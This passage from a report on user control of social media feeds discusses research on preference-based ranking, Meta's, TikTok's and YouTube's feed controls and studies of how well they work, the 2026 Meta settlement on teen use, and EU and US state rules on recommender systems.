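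The gap between the feeds may narrow with time. Compass feeds matched people's wishes well from the start and stayed level. The simpler version began much lower and improved by about 6 percentage points more per session than Compass, but it was still behind at the end of the ten days.

People used Compass almost entirely to ask for topics, such as Champions League football or restaurants in New York. They hardly ever asked for a slower pace or for help with compulsive watching, although the tool accepted free text. A feed full of videos that someone asked for can still keep them up until two in the morning, so there is still a case for a cap or a click-to-expand button even with a better ranking objective.

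*Bonsai*, a 2025 system for personalised feeds, goes further than Compass by letting people build a feed without the platform's ranking. Barua and colleagues group it with tools that let users choose sources or write filtering rules. Such feeds can be very precise, but they take effort to set up and lose what an engagement ranking has learned from millions of other users.

### Using a feed that someone else built

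Most people will never build a feed, but on Bluesky anybody can publish one, and anybody else can add it to their app with a tap. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator and gets back a ranked list of posts to display. Bluesky doesn't restrict how the operator makes the list. Users can choose from tens of thousands of these feeds.

Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, report on a Bluesky feed they run. It shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. From its launch in March 2025 to mid-September, an average of 1,029 people used it each day, without advertising or payment. About half of those who visited more than five times largely stopped using it after a week. Among the rest, use was only slightly lower after 16 weeks than in the second week. One user said it had made Bluesky useful again for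 following research, after their home feed had filled up with politics.

Greenwood and Garg followed willing users of a chosen feed for longer than any other study in this area. Their result contrasts with the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, where people with a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. Greenwood and Garg's users went looking for the feed, and several hundred of them came back nearly every day. But the study had no control group, academics who want to read about papers are an easy audience to please, and the people who left didn't say why. The study shows that a feed with a narrow objective can keep a loyal following, but not how many users in general would want one.

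### "People can't say what they want"

A feed that follows instructions doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 said that their feeds got repetitive, but 9 couldn't say what they wanted instead. One pointed out that you can't search for a hobby you've never heard of. In the test of *PILOT*, six of ten people had the same trouble asking for variety. Popowski's experiment also supports this point, since hints about what to think about didn't much help the group that wrote with them.

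But people can often recognise what they want even when they can't describe it. Milli's participants had no trouble saying yes or no to individual tweets. Xie and Qi, who work for Xiaohongshu, built an assistant on this principle. After about 20 posts, it offers to tell the user what the feed mostly contains and suggests a few options to click on, such as more travel or a complete surprise. It asks at most one further question, then gradually mixes in new posts.

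In a laboratory study with 28 people, those with the assistant explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves. The median number of characters typed was 0 in the assistant group and 73 in the chat group.

This answers the objection about effort, but it is less clear that the clicks express what people wanted all along. A person who is bored and sees "more travel" may click on it just because it is there. Brown's worry about preferences that people form only when asked applies here, especially when a platform writes the options. Similarly, people who had been through Popowski's interview gave lower ratings even to posts from their own first description. They may have discovered what they really cared about, or picked up new standards from the interviewer.

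A trial could show people their criteria again a month later and ask whether they still agree with them. None of the trials of interviews or assistants ran long enough to do this. The evidence so far is strongly against giving people an empty text box and moderately in favour of asking them about examples.

### Would users narrow what they see?

The audit of Twitter gives some reason to expect that people who can say what they want in a feed will choose to hear from their own side. The feed based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other. Some of Popowski's participants found their interview feeds too narrow, and one called theirs "extremely repetitive".

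The posts available may partly explain this. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had been selected for engagement. People who reject insults from an opponent might still welcome a good argument, but the pool may have contained few. Popowski's system instead accumulated conditions until few good posts were left. One Star Wars fan got a feed with less Star Wars in it, apparently because the other conditions had diluted the effect of the Star Wars one.

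Designers can also reduce the narrowing without overriding users' preferences. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet instead of a random one, the feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. In the earlier example, this would affect only the two places filled by tweets the reader was indifferent about. Compass feeds were about as varied as the comparison group's, though a study of 15 people could have missed a real difference.

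Compared with these feeds, engagement ranking shows people more of their opponents, but Milli's participants felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets it chose, so losing that contact may not matter much. Some feeds are also meant to be narrow. Paper Skygest can reasonably leave out topics such as football because its users can swipe to another feed.

The objection to letting users set the ranking is strongest for someone who gets all their news from one feed and asks it to leave out everyone they disagree with. A designer can explain what is missing and let that person decide, if showing a range of views is meant to benefit them. But if it is meant to benefit everyone else by keeping citizens in touch with each other, neither the person's preference nor any measure of autonomy or satisfaction can settle whether the feed should leave those views out.

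Reserving some of the feed for posts that don't meet the criteria is a simple precaution against less political kinds of narrowing. The sleep-reminder experiment suggested that a recommender system can learn about a taste from a video it would never have picked. Strict criteria would prevent such discoveries. If one post in ten didn't have to meet the criteria, users could find new interests and correct the feed when they liked a surprise. Users could set that share themselves, and some probably would, since the "Adventure" setting was one of the two most popular features in the TikTok mockup.

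## Controls that platforms already offer

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Meta gave users of Instagram, Threads and Facebook new ways to give the ranking system their preferences. TikTok, YouTube, X and Bluesky offer their own controls, ranging from a "not interested" button to a free choice of feeds.

### Meta's topic lists and requests

Instagram's Your Algorithm tool shows users a list of topics that Instagram has drawn up from their activity, and they can add or remove topics. It became available to all American users of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in December 2025. According to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*, an icon in the top-right corner of Reels opens the list, and users can review sample videos for each topic. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram brought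 the tool to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explained the technology in a post that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking systems have long represented posts as coordinates on a map, where similar posts lie close together. A photo of an actor's outfit, for example, is near a video about menswear. People couldn't read the map because it consisted only of numbers, but large language models can now label a cluster of posts "men's fashion", which gives users something they can add or delete.

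Users can't request more posts from the accounts they follow, a limit that Bell (2026) put in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. This is odd because Mosseri regrets in his own post that following accounts is no longer a useful way to shape the feed. He says Instagram is working on requests for people, moods and types of content. Later in June, Instagram was testing or considering easier ways to reach the topic list, such as dragging down the home screen. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that these changes still didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

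Threads, Meta's rival to X, launched Dear Algo in February 2026. Users describe in a public post what they want to see more or less of, and the request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* lists Meta's examples, which include more posts during live basketball games and fewer about television shows the user hasn't watched yet. A private version followed in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days. These periods suit a basketball game, but someone who never wants to see diet tips again would have to repeat a seven-day request every week.

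Facebook got its own version of Your Algorithm in October 2026. It has a topic list and accepts requests in plain language. It covers the main feed and Reels, and users can open it from the three-dot menu on every post. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when somebody marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

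Those two buttons date from 2022, when they were called "Show more" and "Show less", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes Meta as saying that pressing one "temporarily" changed the ranking score of similar posts. When a user adds an interest in the new tool, Facebook likewise gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026).

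A temporary boost probably works as a trial. If the user watches the gardening videos it brings in, the system will predict more interest in gardening and keep recommending them after the boost ends. If the user scrolls past them to watch celebrity gossip, gardening videos may become less frequent again. In the two-selves model, the reflective self can ask for a topic, but what the impulsive self watches strongly influences whether the system keeps recommending it.

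### Choosing a topic and choosing an objective

Other platforms' controls differ in how much of the ranking they let users change:

| Control | What the user chooses | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram, Facebook) | Topics, and on Facebook also requests in words | Raises or lowers some posts |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Requests in words, for up to seven days | Raises or lowers some posts |
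| TikTok's "Not Interested" button and keyword filters | What to see less of | Lowers or removes some videos |
| YouTube's feedback buttons | Videos and channels to see less of | Lowers or removes some videos |
| "Following" feed (X) | Posts from followed accounts, by date | Replaces the engagement ranking |
| Custom feeds (Bluesky) | Any feed that somebody has published | Replaces the ranking with the feed's own |

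Only the last two let the user choose a different ranking objective. With the others, the user can change the subject of the feed while the platform still ranks for engagement. Suppose that somebody adds gardening to their topics, and the platform gives every gardening post a bonus of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Post | Engagement score | Score with the bonus | Chance that the user will be glad they saw it |
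|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity prank | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Neighbours fight over a hedge | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| How to prune roses | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The bonus moves the hedge fight to the top and leaves the pruning guide last. A bigger bonus would lift the guide above the prank but never above the fight, because both gardening posts get the same bonus. Ranking by the last column would put the guide first.

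A request in words can be more precise than a topic. "Practical gardening tips, no arguments" would keep out the hedge fight if the system followed it. But the company still decides how much weight a request gets relative to everything else in the score. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less", Meta (2022) explained that these buttons produced far fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which supply billions of examples. Meta trained a model to predict what people would press and added its predictions to the existing recommendation system, so the user's answer became one more influence on the score alongside thousands of other signals.

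The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published a parent's account of trying to retrain a son's YouTube feed by pressing "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos. The parent would have preferred a menu of recommender systems, such as a "hate-free" one or one run by a favourite chess channel. Bluesky's custom feeds come close to such a menu. They also avoid the problem of expiring requests, because an added feed keeps its ranking rule for as long as its operator maintains it.

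### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Even a fake slider can make people feel in control, so researchers have to check how the buttons affect the feed. The largest independent test is still *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), carried out for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension, covering about 568 million videos.

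The extension let people reject a video by clicking "Stop Recommending". In a randomised experiment, Mozilla compared four of YouTube's own controls by how well they kept similar videos away afterwards. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged which videos were similar. The results were:

| YouTube control | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
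| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

With "Not interested", 89 out of every 100 unwanted recommendations still appeared. Blocking a channel probably worked best because similar videos often come from the same channel, and the instruction leaves little to interpret. "Not interested" could refer to the subject, the presenter or just that one video. YouTube would be wrong to remove all cooking from someone's feed because they rejected one recipe, and some of the "unwanted" recommendations may have been videos that people would have liked. Still, people who press "Not interested" presumably expect it to do more.

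The answers to Mozilla's survey were more mixed than its summary, which says people feel the controls don't change their recommendations "at all". According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% of participants saw no change, 23% had mixed results, and 27.6% said the unwanted recommendations had stopped. In the mixed cases, the videos often went away for a while and then came back.

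The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were probably unhappier with YouTube than most users. This affects the survey more than the experiment, because random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair. The experiment's main weakness is its age, as YouTube may have changed its buttons since 2022.

### An audit of TikTok with cloned accounts

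A similar button on TikTok did much better. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with the same history differently and compare their feeds.

To give an account an interest in cooking, they first used it to search for cooking, watch 25 of the results, and scroll through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. They did the same with fitness and sports betting.

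In a preliminary test, copies of a cooking account then behaved in three ways for another 200 videos:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with watching, to about the level of an account with no history, so each account had to press it only nine or ten times in 200 videos. The main experiment ran five comparisons of pressing and skipping for each topic, and the button did significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs. The accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it, so the button outweighed what TikTok normally treats as a strong sign of interest.

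The researchers next tested whether the effect would last. Some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic, while others with the same history continued to skip or reject them. If the first kind got significantly more of the topic, Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
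| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The accounts that relapsed had started watching the videos again, so this doesn't show that the button's effect fades by itself. If the feed ignored what people watched, those who had changed their minds about cooking would be stuck with their earlier choice. But the log looks the same when somebody who has quit gambling gives in and watches gambling videos on a bad evening. TikTok could tell the two cases apart by asking users, or by letting them mark topics they want to avoid even if they watch them.

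"Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's YouTube study but cut them by 84% in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok study. The platforms may treat the button differently, but the studies also tested it differently. Mozilla's volunteers were real people, many of whom presumably had years of viewing history and a mixture of interests. Kaplan's accounts were new, had one interest each and pressed the button on every video they recognised as being about that interest. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less persistent, and that a statistically clear effect can still fall short of what people expect. The TikTok result is best read as showing what the button can do under good conditions.

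The button can work only if users find it. On TikTok, it is in the "Share" menu or appears when the user presses and holds on a video, and Kaplan and colleagues think many people may not know about it. TikTok also lets users filter out keywords or refresh the whole feed, but the company says in its documentation that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app."

### How many people use the controls

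*You Don't Bring Me Flowers (2025)* reports one of the few figures on the use of controls that come from a platform's own data. It covers about 27,000 users of Kuaishou, also known as Kwai, over a month in 2022. Together they watched about 32 million videos, but only about 29% of the users gave negative feedback even once, for instance by clicking "Do not recommend" or "Report".

People seem to use buttons on posts more than settings pages. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to their feeds, 21 participants had marked posts "Not interested", but only 3 had chosen topics from a list. Some participants complained that platforms responded slowly or not at all. Barua and colleagues attribute the low use of controls partly to how hard it is to see their effects. They add that people rarely discover settings outside the feed and tend to forget the ones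 they find. On platforms with custom feeds, only a small fraction of users build one, though many more may use feeds that others have built.

More people leave the default when the alternative is easy to find and takes effect immediately. Gauthier and colleagues recruited X users in 2023 and found that 24% were already using the chronological feed. A similar share of MovieLens users tried another algorithm when the site offered a choice. Both figures may be too high for the general public, because the first comes from people who joined a study and the second from users of a film-rating site.

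It is tempting to conclude that the other three quarters prefer the default. But people may keep a default because they like it, don't know there is an alternative, can't be bothered to change it, or assume that the company picked the best option. Here is an invented example of how much this can matter. Of 1,000 users, 300 would prefer a chronological feed and 700 an engagement-ranked one, but only a tenth of those who dislike their default ever change it:

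| Default feed | Users who change it | Users with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked | 30 of the 300 who prefer date order | 30 (3%) |
| Chronological | 70 of the 700 who prefer the engagement ranking | 930 (93%) |

The same preferences produce 3% in one case and 93% in the other. A company that saw only the 3% might report that hardly anybody wants a chronological feed, though 30% do. But the opposite default would leave 630 people with a feed they like less. Uptake is decent evidence of what people want only if they know about the setting and can change it easily.

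Meta has made its controls easier to find. In 2022, Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" appeared on posts only "periodically", but they are now in a menu on every post. Instagram has also experimented with shortcuts to its controls. These changes should increase use of the controls, but they mostly help people who already want to adjust something, and would do less for someone absorbed in the feed and not thinking about settings.

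### Why companies offer some kinds of control

Mosseri writes that it is in Instagram's "best interest as a business" to let people shape the app. This is plausible for topic lists, because a user who adds gardening gives the system information that it would otherwise have to infer from many hours of viewing, and people tend to stay longer when recommendations are better. PPC Land reports that improvements to Meta's recommendation systems increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Those improvements came before the new controls, so they don't show that letting people ask for topics has the same effect.

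Meta could also gain good publicity from extending Your Algorithm to the main feed, which Hutchinson expected to be a "PR win" because it answers the complaint that algorithms dictate what people see. Announcing the tool brings that benefit even if few people use it. But Meta's work on shortcuts suggests that it does want people to use the tool, since a company that wanted only publicity could hide it in a menu.

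Platforms have less reason to offer controls that reduce viewing. They earn most of their money from advertising, and a feed that people leave sooner usually means fewer ads, even though it may serve those people well. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people with a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both. Instagram's tool doesn't let users ask for more from the accounts they follow, which would move the feed in that direction. Mosseri attributes the shift away from followed accounts to people moving their personal posts to stories and private messages, which left too little to fill a feed. Both his explanation and the advertising one could be true.

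Meta's *User Control* lists a daily time limit and a sleep mode as tools for limiting use. The time limit is a reminder, and sleep mode stops notifications during chosen hours. Neither changes the order of the feed or how it ends. A topic list doesn't change these either, though it can replace one endless supply of videos with another that suits the user better. That would satisfy the many YouTube users in Lukoff's survey who wanted different content, but not those who wanted to spend less time on the platform.

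The way companies test features adds to this bias. If engineers judge a "show more" button by sessions and daily users, it will look like a failure when it helps people leave, unless the test runs long enough to show whether satisfied users are less likely to quit the app. Giving up some engagement now may still make commercial sense. Platform experts at a workshop agreed that ranking partly by what users say they want can improve retention.

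### What outsiders can't find out

Meta doesn't seem to have published how many people open Your Algorithm, how many change a topic, or how many of those changes still affect the feed a month later. It almost certainly has the figures, because Instagram tested the tool on a limited group from October 2025 before releasing it more widely. Meta tests nearly everything, so it would have compared that group with other users.

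Researchers without such data have to work hard for partial answers. Kaplan and colleagues modified the TikTok app, intercepted its network traffic and imitated its security signatures, but still studied only accounts with no real preferences. Tests on such accounts can show whether a button removes cooking videos, but not whether anybody is happier afterwards. Mozilla could study real people because thousands of them donated their data, but its browser extension couldn't record what they did in a phone app. Mozilla called on YouTube to give researchers better data access tools, and on lawmakers to protect those who do this work.

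The Kuaishou data show that outsiders can study feedback buttons when detailed records are available, though these records cover only clicks and viewing. A useful data release for Your Algorithm would include how many people saw the control, used it and kept using it, along with survey answers from a random group who had it and another who didn't. Auditors could use cloned accounts to check Facebook's promise of changes within the same session. They would have to ask users whether they were glad of those changes a month later, and would need Meta's records to know what had changed in each person's feed.

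## Designs required by law and by court settlements

Some controls that platforms have been slow to offer are now required, mostly for users under 18. The biggest change comes from a settlement dated August 26, 2026, between Meta and the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of nearly every US state. The states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and misled families about the risks. Meta denies this. The two sides settled in the second week of a trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Its deadlines run from August 27 (PPC Land, 2026).

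### What Meta agreed to

Meta (2026) lists the terms in its announcement, and *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds some details. These are the terms that affect how under-18s use Instagram and Facebook:

| Feature | What the settlement requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised feed | Meta must offer one | Teenagers can choose it, and parents can require it |
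| Autoplay | Meta must offer a way to turn it off | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Prompts | One after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | – |
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | Only a parent can lift it |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Only a parent can lift it |

Direct messages are exempt from the limit and the night block. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours by default.

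Teenagers don't get the non-personalised feed automatically, although news reports have differed on this. California's summary calls it an "option", and Meta says it will periodically remind teenagers that the option exists. EPIC, a US privacy group, also describes the feed and the autoplay control as options for teenagers that parents can turn into defaults. The time limit and the night block, by contrast, apply unless a parent intervenes.

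The settlement's published terms restrict how long teenagers can scroll and when, but they don't cap the number of posts in a feed or require a "show more" button at the end of a list.

The autoplay term may also have less effect than it seems to. Meta says that with autoplay off, teenagers will need a deliberate action "like a tap or swipe" to see more. People already swipe from one Reel to the next, so little will change there if a swipe still starts the next video. The click-to-play design that raised the sense of agency in the TikTok experiment required a separate tap for every video.

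### The feed option in December 2026

Instagram began introducing the feed option in early December. On its help page, quoted in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram promises new protections that month and more in 2027. Teenagers can see a Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

It is less clear who can make this feed the default. Meta announced in August that teenagers would be able to set it as their default themselves. The technology site Engadget reported the change on December 4 in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026), but corrected the article that evening. The corrected version, reprinted by Ammon News as *US teens, and only teens, can have a ‘Following’ feed*, says that only a supervising parent or guardian can change the default. If that is right, a teenager without parental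 supervision can view the Following feed but will see the algorithmic one again on reopening the app. That would be less control than Meta announced, although the rollout had only just started and Meta may still add the setting.

The parents' version isn't strict either, because teenagers whose parents have chosen the Following feed can still open the "For you" feed. It resembles SwitchTube's toggle, except that parents decide which mode comes up first.

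Adults don't get a Following default, though many have asked for one. Mosseri, Instagram's head, explained why in a 2024 question-and-answer session quoted in the corrected article. He said Instagram had tested a Following default several times, and that people used the app "less and less over time" and reported growing less satisfied with it. Some people were happy with the change, he said, while others forgot they were in the test.

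This is important evidence if it's accurate, because Meta asked about satisfaction, while the large outside experiments with chronological feeds mostly measured behaviour and politics. But Meta has an interest in the conclusion, and Mosseri gave no figures. He was also presumably describing people whom Instagram had assigned to the feed, rather than people who had asked for it.

Mosseri also said that users with the Following default sent fewer likes, comments and messages, so their friends used Instagram less too. If that happens among teenagers, a default for everyone would change Instagram much more than a setting that a few families use, so results from one wouldn't predict the effects of the other.

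### Two hours a day and a prompt every 15 minutes

How often the prompts appear depends on how a teenager uses the apps. A teenager who scrolls for two hours without stopping gets seven prompts, one every 15 minutes, before the limit ends the session. One who opens Instagram twelve times a day for ten minutes each time never reaches 15 continuous minutes, and so gets only the two prompts for total use. But a teenager who opens the app that often without much purpose may have as much reason to want help as one who scrolls for one long stretch.

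PBS reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's earlier break reminders when they were optional. Meta made them the default for teenagers after it launched Teen Accounts in 2024, but users could still swipe the notification away. The new prompts come more often, which could make them more effective or just more annoying. In the Chirp trial, most of the people interviewed strongly disliked a pop-up that appeared after 20 minutes.

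The daily limit doesn't have this weakness, because a teenager can't swipe it away. It covers both apps together, and Meta says it will count time across several accounts if it detects that they belong to the same person. The limit won't reduce the time spent by anyone who already uses the apps for less than two hours a day, though it could affect how they plan their time.

### The clauses that depend on TikTok and YouTube

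Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so the settlement includes incentives for Meta's rivals to join. If they do, Meta's limit becomes one hour per app and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The one-hour limit sounds twice as strict, but the current limit is shared between two apps and the new one wouldn't be. Here is what would happen to two invented teenagers who always use all the time they are allowed, up to what they want:

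| Time wanted per day | Under the current limit | Under one hour per app |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours on Instagram | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1½ hours on Instagram and 1½ on Facebook | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The second teenager gains nothing from the stricter rule, although limits on TikTok and YouTube might still reduce their total screen time. Someone who used all four apps up to the limit could spend four hours a day on them.

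Part of Meta's payment also depends on its rivals. Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years, of which about $12.7 billion is certain. The other $5.3 billion becomes due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each make a matching payment. Half of the $5.3 billion is tied to each company's payment. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok. Neither company had agreed by early December, according to the corrected Engadget article. California puts Meta's total payment at up to $17 billion and counts 51 attorneys general, while Meta counts 52. California's list leaves out Texas, which explains the difference in the number of attorneys general and perhaps the difference in the total.

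Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless the rivals join, which would extend them to ten. An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance annually for the first five years and report to the states. The ten-year terms will not have these annual audits in their last five years. California's office says the auditor will have "expansive access" and can raise concerns directly with the attorneys general. That is far more access than outside researchers get, but the auditor can confirm that the Following option is available and works without learning whether it benefits users.

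### Europe: a choice for adults too

In the European Union, adults as well as teenagers have the right to a feed without profiling. Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, concern feeds.

Article 25 bars platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". It doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's consumer and data protection laws. It doesn't list infinite scroll or autoplay, so regulators and courts have to decide whether a particular feed violates it.

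Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that their recommender systems use, and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears. The article does not require platforms to offer more than one.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. A feed of followed accounts in date order would qualify, as would a list of the most popular videos in a country. The option doesn't have to be the default or meet any standard of quality.

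A Dutch case concerned how easy the option must be to use. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to find and kept returning users to the profiled ones. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group and ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission and regulators should handle such questions, not national courts. The argument has some merit, since a platform could otherwise face different rules for the same button across the EU's 27 countries.

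The court was right to care whether the choice lasts. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to choose the same feed 3,650 times a year if the app reset the choice each time, and would sometimes forget. Resets also make uptake look low, because the figures leave out people who chose the non-profiled feed and were then switched back.

The Commission has gone further in its cases on addictive design, opening proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to keep its TikTok Lite rewards programme, which gave people points for tasks such as watching videos, out of the EU. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It considered TikTok's time-management tools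 too easy to dismiss, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not final. A company can respond to preliminary findings or offer changes before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Neither the settlement nor Article 38 restricts infinite scroll. If the Commission's view prevails, Europe could become the first large test of a feed that stops.

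### New York and California: changing the default for children

Two American states have passed laws that require a child's feed to be non-personalised unless a parent consents to a personalised one. The settlement instead makes a personalised feed the default for teenagers, and either the teenager or a parent can change it.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, forbids what it calls "addictive feeds" for under-18s without parental consent. Children can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025.

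California's law, also from 2024, contains a similar restriction and sets a default limit, which parents can change, of one hour a day on personalised feeds. From January 2027 it requires platforms to establish users' ages instead of acting only when they know a user is a child. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged the law on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025, but held that individual companies would have to bring part of the challenge themselves because their feeds differ. Meta did so in November 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges the restrictions on personalised feeds.

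The legal dispute is partly about whether ranking posts counts as speech. Companies argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of editing, which the US Constitution protects. States argue that they are regulating a product feature, since a child can still see any given post by looking for it. The case for protection seems stronger when a platform ranks by standards it has chosen, such as demoting hateful posts, than when software ranks by whatever keeps each child watching. Real feeds combine both kinds of ranking, so it is hard to restrict the second without affecting the first.

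### Who ends up with control?

These rules differ in who gets control. Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA give it to users, who can ignore the option or change their minds. That respects their autonomy in principle, but few people use optional settings. The Dutch ruling made the choice more valuable without forcing it on anyone.

The settlement's time limit and night block give control to parents, and their effect on a teenager's autonomy depends on what the teenager wants. A 16-year-old who stays up watching until two in the morning and regrets it gets a commitment device that is hard to cancel in the moment, even though they didn't set it up. Another 16-year-old who spends the same hours following a photography community loses something they value and has to persuade a parent to restore it. The objection that such limits are paternalistic is weaker for children than for adults, but the settlement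 treats a 13-year-old the same as someone a month short of 18.

Children whose parents never respond to requests would have the strictest limits and the least say over the ranking. They can't get the default limit lifted, although families are supposed to adjust it, and they apparently can't have the Following feed as a default, because only a supervising parent can select it.

Few of the rules set limits that nobody can lift. One exception is the settlement's ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which doesn't concern the feed. If the Commission makes TikTok abandon infinite scroll altogether, that would be another exception, and it would apply to adults as well. People who scroll to relax could lose out, unless TikTok replaced endless scrolling with a "show more" button.

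### Arguments about the settlement

Critics think the settlement leaves too much to teenagers and parents. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* welcomes the shift from fines to design changes, but objects that key features for maximising engagement stay on by default. This is a fair description of the personalised feed and autoplay. EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but notes that about 30% of the money isn't guaranteed.

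Others doubt that the protections will work as described. Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center, which has audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies, told PBS that it was "a little premature" to judge. Some researchers have found earlier protections ineffective.

Defenders can answer that the strongest terms apply by default. NPR's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) reports that researchers and advocates applauded the changes, especially the restrictions at night and during school. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told NPR that about half of children report at least one symptom of dependency on social media. That figure would support a default that applies to everyone, but one symptom is a low threshold, so it doesn't show that half of all children need a two-hour limit.

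Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. The states could have held out for a non-personalised default, but they might have lost at trial, and appeals could have delayed any change for years. California's law illustrates the risk, because its default is stronger as written but Meta has challenged it in court.

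The choice of which features became defaults is harder to defend. Self-control problems give some reason for a night block, and the evidence for a chronological feed is mixed, so making it optional is reasonable. But many people say autoplay makes them feel less in control. Turning it off by default would have done little harm, since anyone who missed it could turn it back on.

### Measuring what the rules do

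The settlement's feed option is too new to have produced results, but it creates several natural experiments, in which a rule affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their habits.

Florida and New Mexico are the only states that didn't join, so researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers elsewhere, before and after the change. Here are some invented figures for daily minutes on Instagram:

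| Teenagers in | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating states | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Florida and New Mexico | 78 | 74 | −4 |

Use fell by 4 minutes even where the rules didn't apply, perhaps because Instagram was becoming less fashionable. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 10 minutes (14 − 4). This assumes that use would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. With just two comparison states, one local event could distort the result, and Florida has its own law restricting social media accounts for younger teenagers. Meta might also apply some of the changes in the comparison states.

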